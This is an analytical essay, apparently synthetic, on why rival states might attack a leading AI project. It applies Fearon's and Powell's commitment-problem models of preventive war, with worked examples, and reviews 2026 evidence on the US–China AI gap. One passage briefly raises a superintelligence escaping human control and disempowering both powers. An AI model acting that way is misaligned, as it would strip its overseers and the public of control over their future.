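# Shifting power, commitment problems and preventive action against a leading AI project

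## What rivals fear from a leading AI project

Preventive action against an AI project is sabotage or an attack meant to stop a competitor from becoming much more powerful later. Several American companies openly intend to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental work, and some analysts expect that the first state or company to succeed will gain power over all the others. Anyone who stands to lose from that has a reason to interfere before the work is complete. The project can promise to use its AI for everyone's benefit, but such a promise is hard to rely on. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop it from doing so. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell developed the standard models of this problem.

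Suppose a project in one country, the leader, expects that within a year it will finish an AI system far more capable than any person. Its directors announce that every country will share in the medicines, cheap energy and scientific results, and that nobody will use the system to coerce anyone. A second country, the rival, has nuclear weapons and an AI project that is perhaps eighteen months behind. Today the rival's missiles deter attack, and its agents might be able to damage the leader's data centres. Once the leader's system works, both defences may fail, leaving the rival no way to respond if the promise turns out to be false. The rival's government therefore has to decide now whether to believe the promise. Even if the people who made it are sincere, they may be out of office or overruled by the time it has to be kept.

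Companies run the most advanced American AI projects, but a foreign state may treat their lead as the US government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, gives several reasons. The government can buy capabilities from companies that stay independent, and it has already made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government and the companies may also develop closer ties, or foreign officials may believe in ties that do not exist. When DeepMind, part of Google's parent company, built a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers took it as a sign of American state power.

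### The terms

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines superintelligence as AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes it as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. AGI might lead to superintelligence quickly, because AI systems that can do AI research could build better successors, which could then build even better ones. This feedback is called an intelligence explosion.

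A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all others and keep doing so. The requirement that it last is hard to meet. In Katja Grace's online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant offered the American atomic monopoly after 1945 as a possible example. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and was unlikely to collapse after losing a few more cities. Such an advantage is even harder to gain over a country that now has nuclear weapons because, as Patell and Guest point out, the leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could accept.

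An inclusive pledge is a promise that a powerful AI will serve all of humanity, rivals included. It is a credible commitment only if others expect the leader to keep it, either because keeping it will be in the leader's interest or because breaking it will be impossible. Public statements often mix inclusion with competition. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, titled an August 2026 essay "The future is for everyone", but as Rendall and colleagues note, he also stresses in it the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

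A state acts preventively when it attacks because it fears the other side will become stronger, as when it bombs a half-built weapons plant. If it bombs an airfield because it thinks the planes there will attack tomorrow, it acts preemptively. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two terms. Katzke and Futerman, for example, use "preemptive" for attacks on an unfinished AI project that are preventive in this sense.

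### Early writing on the idea

The worry predates today's AI companies. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) considered a world in which advanced AI or molecular manufacturing could run arms production without human labour. Roughly equal powers would feel pressure to rearm before their rivals, and as their forces grew, whoever struck first would gain an advantage. Gubrud doubted that any nation would get a decisive lead, because competitors would hurry to catch up and nuclear weapons would still deter attack until the new technology was very refined.

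Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) addresses a dispute over regulating AI research. Some writers wanted rules to slow the research, and others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman explained how the AI case differs from the nuclear one.

Two years later Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described how a small lead could become a very large one. In their account, drones and other automated weapons do little to upset the balance between great powers, because a state slightly behind can still deter with older weapons. They saw the danger in how fast an intelligence explosion would produce new capabilities. A rival a few months behind could be many technological generations behind, which might let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent. The first five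 nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and Soviet spies helped shorten the first of those intervals. Shulman and Armstrong argued that gaps of that length in AI would allow a monopoly with far less sacrifice than the United States would have needed to keep its own after 1949. They expected states that distrusted one another with such power to speed up research and bring it under government control.

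Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide readership. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom supposed that intelligence agencies would start to monitor AI researchers once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be close. Governments could then promptly nationalize a project that made enough progress. To track only the leader, they might need to watch just a few of the best-funded projects. Carrigan found this politically naive, partly because it assumed that technology firms were not already tied to the national security state. The online essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* similarly guessed that the US military would at some point confiscate the work from whichever private firm was doing it.

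Bostrom's book also contains an early form of the inclusive pledge, the "common good principle", which holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. In his review *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Miles Brundage thought this was a worthy principle for AI researchers to absorb, but was unsure how much progress it represented, since people had called for building values into technology before.

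A government can nationalize a project on its own soil, but it must steal from, bargain with or destroy a project abroad. Later writers gave more attention to foreign projects. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligence at all, predicts that governments would be highly motivated to obtain or destroy such a capability, by force or subterfuge. Katzke and Futerman then cited the danger of attack as a reason to reject the case for an American race to superintelligence. They argued that if the technology would bring the military dominance that advocates of racing expect, adversaries would have grounds to stop the United States from getting it.

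### The argument in five premises

With the inclusive pledge added, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The leader's success would shift power far and fast.
2. Once dominant, the leader could gain by breaking its pledge, and nobody could make it keep the pledge.
3. Rivals foresee this.
4. By acting now, a rival could stop or delay the project at a cost below the loss it expects from letting the project succeed.
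5. No available agreement is better for both sides.

Hence rivals have reason to act.

Advocates of racing often state the power shift as a fact. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, asserts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Katzke and Futerman assume this for the sake of argument and describe what it would require. Military capability would have to increase suddenly, because if it improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and roughly keep up. AI would also have to undermine an opponent's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation, and whether it could do so is disputed. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors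 destructive capabilities. If AGI mainly spread those capabilities, the leader's success would be dangerous but would not make the leader dominant.

The claim about the pledge requires only that the leader would gain from betrayal and that no one could prevent or punish it. The leader may be sincere, and betrayal may even be unlikely. States normally punish a broken promise afterwards, with sanctions or by refusing to deal again. Shulman and Armstrong saw that this might fail, because a country that violated an AI treaty by secretly setting off an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. The rival also stands to lose an unusual amount. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the United States would use its advantage to undermine another country's survival.

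Even a rival that fully trusted the leader's pledges could fear that the leader would lose control of its own system. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that a superintelligence outside American control could disempower both the United States and China, which for China would be no better than American dominance.

Rivals can see the threat in what the leader's own side publishes. Katzke and Futerman point to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", the year in which the Soviet Union broke up. A government in Beijing or Moscow would have reason to find that alarming. A state convinced that the leader is about to dominate it has the same incentive to strike whether or not the technology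 could ever deliver dominance. Patell and Guest stress, however, that rivals may be far from convinced. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one against others.

Such doubts lower the loss that the rival expects, which it weighs against the harm it would suffer from attacking. Katzke and Futerman concede that an attack which brought full-scale nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker as gravely as the project itself does. The rival would have to think that it could keep the fighting limited, for instance by using cyber operations or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. Even then, attacking would have to look better than waiting, so the leader may not need to convince the rival entirely. According to Patell and Guest, making adversaries somewhat more confident that the United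 States will not trample them might be enough to keep them from going to war.

Katzke and Futerman reject the premise about agreements. In their model, each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the others to, so a treaty with reliable verification could satisfy everyone. Shulman and Armstrong thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that the obstacles were also greater. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large, recognizable equipment, AI research needs skilled people and computers. Checking on it would require very intrusive monitoring of both throughout the territory of every participating state.

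### Incentive, forecast and justification

Rivals would therefore have a reason to act, but they might not do so. The essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a stark example of the incentive, in which Russia hears that America will have nuclear weapons next year and must either surrender or try a desperate gambit to destroy the programme. Real governments have other things to weigh and may not see the choice in these terms.

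Rendall and colleagues accept, citing Bostrom among others, that states afraid of a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war, but they see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over a threatened shift in the balance of power, and they think an attack would become especially likely if a rival could see an intelligence explosion under way.

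Experts accordingly differ on how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place two groups at opposite ends of the range: Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who propose deterring bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them, think it most likely, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND think it least likely. Someone can accept that all five premises describe what pushes governments towards attacking and still agree with Burdette about how often that pressure would lead to an attack.

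A reason to attack also does not make an attack right. The argument compares only what the rival would gain or lose, and leaves out the people the attack would kill, the countries that an escalating war would draw in, and the possibility that this leader would have kept its word. A government may also count its own loss of power as a catastrophe when its citizens would not. The Astral Codex Ten essay says the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons in 1947, before the Soviets had a bomb. It calls the logic sound, and says America held back because its leaders "weren't psychos".

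## Why a rising power cannot credibly promise restraint

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would have done better to accept the eventual settlement at the start. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. A government's expectation that it will gain more from a war than it loses does not explain why it fights, because its opponent could have conceded most of the gain in advance and spared both sides the losses. The lack of a world government to stop states from using force explains why they can fight, but not why they would want to when a deal would leave both sides better off.

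Scholars used to explain a war by what the attacker wanted from it. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, that approach struggled to explain why most pairs of states never fight, including some with serious conflicts of interest. A newer approach, which treats war as a failure of bargaining, has replaced it in widely used textbooks.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. A settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War also causes losses of c for A and w for B, measured in the same units as the territory's value.

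On average A gets p − c from a war, so it prefers any settlement in which x is larger than that. B gets 1 − p − w, so it prefers any settlement that leaves it more, which means any x smaller than p + w. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war whenever

p − c < x < p + w

These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is c + w, the total cost of the war, so as long as war costs anything, at least one deal is better for both sides than fighting.

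Fearon gives the example of two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

A stronger state gets a better deal, but its strength does not by itself make war more likely. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war moves from 0.4–0.6 to 0.7–0.9 but stays just as wide. Its width depends on the cost of war relative to the value of what is in dispute, so two states with little to win from each other have a wide range even if a war between them would do little damage.

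Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. The governments must recognize that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. They must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share worth the same on average. And they must be able to divide whatever they are arguing about, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

### Why states miss the deal

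Even so, rational governments might fail to reach a deal because they have private information, because the thing in dispute seems indivisible, or because they cannot rely on each other to keep the deal.

Private information can hide the bargaining range. If both players in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split satisfies both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff, and some facts lose their value once the other side has them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. Japan could not change their minds by announcing that its forces were good, and revealing its war plans would have made winning harder.

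Indivisible goods are rarer than they look. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. A throne cannot be divided, but Fearon notes that states can usually add side payments, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that even two states that cannot split a territory could draw lots for it, with odds equal to their chances in a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser could refuse to hand the territory over, so Powell counts these cases as commitment problems too.

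Powell also thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength, yet many such wars go on much longer. In the 1930s, better information made war between Britain and Germany more likely. Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war after it had become surer, when the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could no longer "see any way of accommodating him".

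### The preventive-war condition

To study commitment on its own, Fearon assumes that both sides know everything relevant, including each other's aims. The rising side and the declining side divide one unit of value in each of infinitely many periods. Both care less about later periods, so a unit in the next period is worth d units now, where d is between 0 and 1. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − d). In each period the rising side demands a share, and the declining side accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole unit in every period from then on. The rising side would win with probability p1 in the first period and with a higher probability, p2, in every later one. War reduces the declining side's payoff by w.

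The solution starts with the second period, when the shift is complete. A war would then be worth (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − w to the declining side. The rising side has no reason to leave it more than that, so it demands a share of p2 + w(1 − d) in every period from then on.

Now go back to the first period. The rising side would like to avoid a war while it is still weak, and the most it can offer is the whole of that period's unit. The best peace that the declining side can expect is therefore worth

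1 + d[(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − w]

Fighting at once is worth

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − w

The declining side attacks if the second amount is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − d and cancelling terms reduces this to

d·p2 − p1 > w(1 − d)²

In Fearon's rough formulation, a preventive attack is rational for a declining state when the decline it expects is too large relative to the cost of fighting.

Suppose d is 0.9, which makes the whole stream worth 10, and p1 is 0.4. The table compares a large shift, a small shift, and a large shift when war is very expensive.

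| Later chance that the rising side wins (p2) | Cost of war to the declining side (w) | War now | Best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 1.09 | Attack |
| 0.44 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.68 | Peace |
| 0.95 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

In the top row, the rising side will demand 0.99 of every unit once it is strong. The declining side can get 1 now and almost nothing later, so it attacks. In the middle row, the declining side keeps 0.52 of every later unit, just enough to make peace better than war. With these numbers, it attacks once p2 passes about 0.45, because a war costing 0.4 uses up only 4 per cent of the total value in dispute.

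The formula gives the wrong answer for the bottom row. With w at 6, the left side is 0.455 and the right side only 0.06, which would mean an attack. But the formula also implies that the rising side demands 0.95 + 0.6, or 1.55 units out of every 1. The declining side's share cannot fall below zero, so its two options have to be compared directly. War is worth 6 − 6 = 0 to the declining side, while peace can be worth 1, since the rising side can hand over the whole first unit even if it takes everything afterwards. When p2 is 0.95, peace holds for any w above 5, which is half the value of the stream.

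### What the rising side cannot promise

In the top row of the table, both sides could do better than war. Suppose war would also cost the rising side 0.4, so that fighting now is worth 3.6 to it. If the two sides split every unit 42 to 58 forever, the rising side would get 4.2 and the declining side 5.8.

In the second period, the rising side could keep to its 0.42, which is worth 4.2 from that point on, or demand 0.99, which is worth 9.9. The declining side would accept the higher demand, because a war would by then be worth only 0.1 to it. Both sides can foresee this in the first period, so the offer of a permanent split is not credible.

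If an outside power could enforce the split, the rising side's chance of victory could climb to 0.95 without causing a war. Growth in power is dangerous here only because the rising side cannot commit itself to keeping the split later. Great strength alone does not give anyone a reason for preventive war either. If the stronger side's chance of winning had always been 0.95, the weaker side would get poor terms, but it would gain nothing by fighting now rather than later.

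The declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting harsher terms, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would not need to attack in the first period. But once the second period arrives, it will be better off giving in than fighting, and the rising side knows this.

The commitment problem can arise even when the rising side has no hidden hostility. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, though it may not expect to be attacked. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States, even if it went on to take Saudi Arabia. Fearon argues that the United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining great bargaining power through its control over oil. One could predict that fewer competing sellers would mean higher prices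 without knowing Saddam Hussein's intentions. Rivals of a leading AI project could likewise fear the bargaining power it would gain, even if its directors were sincere.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Fearon makes a more limited claim about 1914, that fear of Russia's growing military power made Germany more willing to risk war. German and Austrian leaders expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, which could have broken up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would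 back down.

A rising state can sometimes solve the commitment problem by giving up part of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, which reduced the others' incentive to attack. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux objects to the theory because the rising side can limit its own power.

### Powell's general mechanism

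Powell showed that the same reasoning covers several kinds of conflict. Let R be the value that the rising side could secure for itself by force, D the value that the declining side could secure, and V the value of the whole stream. From the next period on, the rising side will insist on at least R(next), which leaves at most V − R(next) for the declining side. Even if the rising side hands over everything in the current period, peace is worth no more than 1 + d[V − R(next)]. The declining side fights if D(now) is larger than that, which is the same as

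d·R(next) − R(now) > V − [R(now) + D(now)]

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two parties save by not fighting. When the shift is larger than the surplus, those savings are too small to make up for the declining party's lost position.

In the running example, war costs each side 0.4, so the surplus is 10 − (3.6 + 5.6), or 0.8. If the chance of victory rises from 0.4 to 0.95, the shift is 4.59, which exceeds the surplus, so war follows. If the chance rises only to 0.44, the shift is zero.

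This test is stricter than Fearon's because in his model the rising side makes all the demands and so keeps the whole surplus. Suppose p2 is 0.5. War is then worth 5.6 to the declining side. In Fearon's model peace is worth only 5.14 to it, so it attacks. If the declining side makes the offers instead, it keeps the surplus and peace is worth 5.86, so it does not attack. For values of p2 between about 0.45 and 0.53, whether there is a war depends on which side sets the terms.

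Powell also works out a version in which war destroys a fixed fraction k of everything in dispute. If both sides are very patient, the declining side attacks when the rising side's chance of victory is about to increase by more than k/(1 − k). If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the declining side attacks only if that increase is more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

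Preventive war is the plainest case of the mechanism, and another is preemption, where whoever strikes first has better odds. Fearon compares preemption to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If either state wins 70 per cent of the time when it strikes first and 30 per cent when it strikes second, no peaceful division is stable unless the two sides' combined costs of war exceed 40 per cent of the stakes. Powell recognised that this too involves a shift of power, because a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which makes the opponent stronger. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause many wars on their own. European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages more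 often narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

The mechanism also applies when the disputed thing is itself a source of military power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. An earlier model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, shows that concessions of this kind need not lead to war. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning only slightly, the stronger side can take a little at a time and the other side never finds it worth fighting. War requires a jump in the odds, which might come from control of a mountain pass, for example. In Fearon's version even a small jump can be enough. Powell shows that this depends on who sets the terms and how the costs of war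 are counted, and that in some cases the jump must again exceed k/(1 − k).

Powell describes one route to war that requires no shift in power. Deterring an enemy year after year costs money, and a war that removed the enemy would end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying far enough ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He seems to have thought deterrence would work, but that paying for it indefinitely might be worse than fighting.

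### Slow shifts

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, studied shifts that take any number of periods and found that even relatively slow ones can cause war if they persist. Powell's condition compares one period with the next, which gives the impression that only sudden changes are dangerous.

The running example shows how this can happen when the declining side makes the offers and so keeps the surplus. If the rising side's chance of victory goes from 0.40 to 0.48 and stops there, peace is worth 6.04 to the declining side and war 5.6, so peace holds. If the chance instead keeps rising by eight points each period until it reaches 0.72 after four steps, no single step is large enough to meet Powell's condition, but peace fails. Even if the rising side gives up everything it has for the first four periods, the declining side gets 3.44 from those periods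 and at most 2.10 from all the later ones. The total of 5.54 is less than the 5.6 it would get from war at the outset.

The rising side can make up for one small loss in the declining side's position, but the losses accumulate and the rising side can offer at most one unit per period. Krainin also found that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay, so a declining state that has tolerated several years of a rival's growth may still attack.

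### Leaders, factions and mistakes

The argument so far treats each state as a single rational actor, but a government consists of people who want different things and make mistakes. Fearon set aside two other explanations for war, that leaders are irrational and that they enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer its harms. He thought both mattered, but that nobody could judge how much without first working out what rational states would do. His own model gave him a reason to suspect that leaders reason badly. If secrets about military strength often led to war, then a leader who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should conclude that the other side was stronger than it had seemed. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning that way.

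Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, modelled leaders whose interests differ from their country's. They define political bias as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country as a whole would. Suppose two equally rich countries are equally likely to win a war that would cost each a tenth of its wealth and give the winner half of the loser's. An unbiased leader would not want to fight, but one with a bias above 1.4 would, unless the other country paid enough to prevent it. If the biases are strong enough, no payment can prevent the war, even when treaties are binding.

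Bias can also favour peace, for instance when a leader expects to lose office after a defeat. But replacing biased leaders would not remove the commitment problem. In Jackson and Morelli's model, two unbiased leaders can always avoid war if they can make payments and enforce treaties, but they may fight if they cannot enforce treaties.

Powell adds a case in which the commitment problem lies inside one of the countries. Suppose that war would destroy a tenth of the value in dispute and that each state has an even chance of winning. If each state were a single actor, both would accept any division that gave each of them between 45 and 55 per cent. But the faction that governs one of them has an even chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90 per cent chance if it wins a war, and whichever faction governs must give the other a fifth of what the country gets. The foreign state's best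 offer is worth 27.5 per cent of the disputed value to the governing faction, while war is worth 33.3 per cent. The domestic opposition would gain from peace and would promise the governing faction a larger share in return, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once in power, so the faction goes to war to protect its position at home.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq produced the sharpest dispute over rationality. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) argued that leaders in both Washington and Baghdad had deluded themselves, and that bargaining theory left out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after defeating it. He called for a new theory of war based on how people actually make decisions.

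*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) argues that the war fits a rationalist account if the shift in power is treated as a state's choice. In its model, a state decides whether to invest in weapons that will make it stronger later. If its opponent were certain to detect the investment, the threat of a preventive attack would deter the state from investing, and there would be no war, however large the potential shift in power. War becomes possible when the investment might go undetected. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government had less trust in its intelligence services to detect a weapons programme in time, and it expected a war with Iraq to bring few losses. North Korea had an actual nuclear programme, but attacking it would have led to far greater losses because it could do enormous damage with conventional weapons.

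Lake accepted much of this, including that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay unarmed. But he asked why Saddam Hussein had kept up the uncertainty about his weapons when war was almost certain, and suggested that Saddam was also trying to deter Iran and rebels at home. Lake added that uncertainty could not have caused the war, because nearly everyone in Washington was convinced that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not sure Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out. They agreed that a full history of the war should include misperceptions, but argued that the war could have happened without them.

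Researchers have since tried to bring more of this into the theory. Lake and Wan describe work on the incentives of individual leaders, on the elites who advise them, and on models of limited rationality. Lake's point about the aftermath of the Iraq War can be expressed in Fearon's terms as an error about w. In the numerical example with the large shift, a government that expects war to cost 0.4 will attack. If the true cost turns out to be 6, it would have done better to accept even the worst peace. The decision depends on what the government believes at the time, which also makes the theory hard to test with statistics. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a test needs a measure of the shifts that leaders expected, not just of the power that states had.

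## Whether an AI lead would shift power far and fast enough

Preventive action makes sense for a rival only if the power shift it expects is larger than what the two sides would lose by fighting. For an AI lead to produce such a shift, the leader's AI must speed up further AI research, the lead must last long enough for the leader to turn it into weapons or wealth, and these must give the leader some advantage over a country with nuclear missiles. Evidence about the first condition has grown quickly in 2026. The third is the most disputed, and Fearon himself doubts it.

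### How a small lead could grow

Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects the use of AI in AI research to amplify whatever lead a country has.

A leader's advantage in ability can grow even if its lead in months stays the same. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can reliably complete by how long they would take a person. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. At the old pace, a leader seven months ahead could handle tasks twice as long as its competitor could. At the new pace, they could be 3.4 times as long, and if the length doubled every month, 128 times as long. The lead in months could also grow if the leader has more computers or stops sharing its methods.

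Some forecasts imply a very steep acceleration in technological progress. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". At that pace, a seven-month lead would amount to nearly six years of progress at the ordinary rate. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

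Physical work limits how much of this would reach the battlefield. Pimpale points to Amdahl's law, which holds that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole process can get. If experiments and construction take 40 per cent of a weapons project's time, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only two and a half times as fast. Fearon adds an organisational limit. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things.

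### AI research and the gap with China in 2026

Anthropic has tested whether its model, Claude, can choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude did as well as the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), on the company's August risk report, gives an overall estimate that AI had made Anthropic's internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That is far below the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Anthropic also describes a later stage in which AI develops its own successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that only the supply of computing power would limit the pace at that stage.

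The United States leads in AI, by well under a year on most measures. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, or seven on average. In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

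In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a widely watched ranking of chatbots. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to twelve months on which American officials had relied might be gone. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 significantly below the best recent models at cyber tasks. Cyber ability bears more directly on power between states than a chatbot ranking does, so K3 probably shifted the balance less than the headlines implied. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of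 training one model on the answers of another.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Such figures are a poor measure of the lead in time, because scores bunch together once a test becomes easy.

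Even the estimates in months depend on method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that companies release models in jumps, so an analyst has to compare the follower with the next leading model above it, with the one below it, or with a line fitted through them all. In Epoch AI's figures, for example, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026. But the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate it would take about seven months to gain eight points.

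### Theft and imitation

Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. Secrets already leak without spies, and Pimpale suspects that the leading laboratories have similar abilities largely because researchers take what they know to new employers. He can easily imagine these leaks stopping once governments treat AI secrets as a matter of national security.

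Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a possible reason K3 failed at the hardest levels of a test of writing software exploits. Distillation also requires access to the original model, so a leader could prevent it by keeping its best system for internal use. Stealing the model would close the gap at once, but the thief would still need enough chips to run it. If computing power sets the pace of further progress, as in Anthropic's last stage, the side with more of it would soon pull ahead again.

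Imitation also affects whether a rival wants to attack. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume, considers the possibility that China would be content to let Americans reach AGI first, expecting to obtain the results by espionage and use them more effectively. If a state with that plan attacked the leading project, it would be sabotaging the work it hopes to copy. A leader that prevents all leaks removes this option, which makes its lead last longer and gives the rival more reason to fear it.

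### What disarming a nuclear power would take

A lead of months might still be decisive if it let the leader escape nuclear retaliation. In his September 2025 essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, published in the Perry World House and RAND volume, Fearon argues that it would not. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is 7 per cent as large as that of the United States and its economy is minuscule, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed one.

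He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can therefore beat a stronger opponent. A leader's conventional superiority would give it limited leverage when a nuclear-armed rival's survival or other vital interests are at stake.

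To change this, the leader would have to remove the rival's second strike, its ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed how the leader might try in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, recorded in November 2025. The leader could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles.

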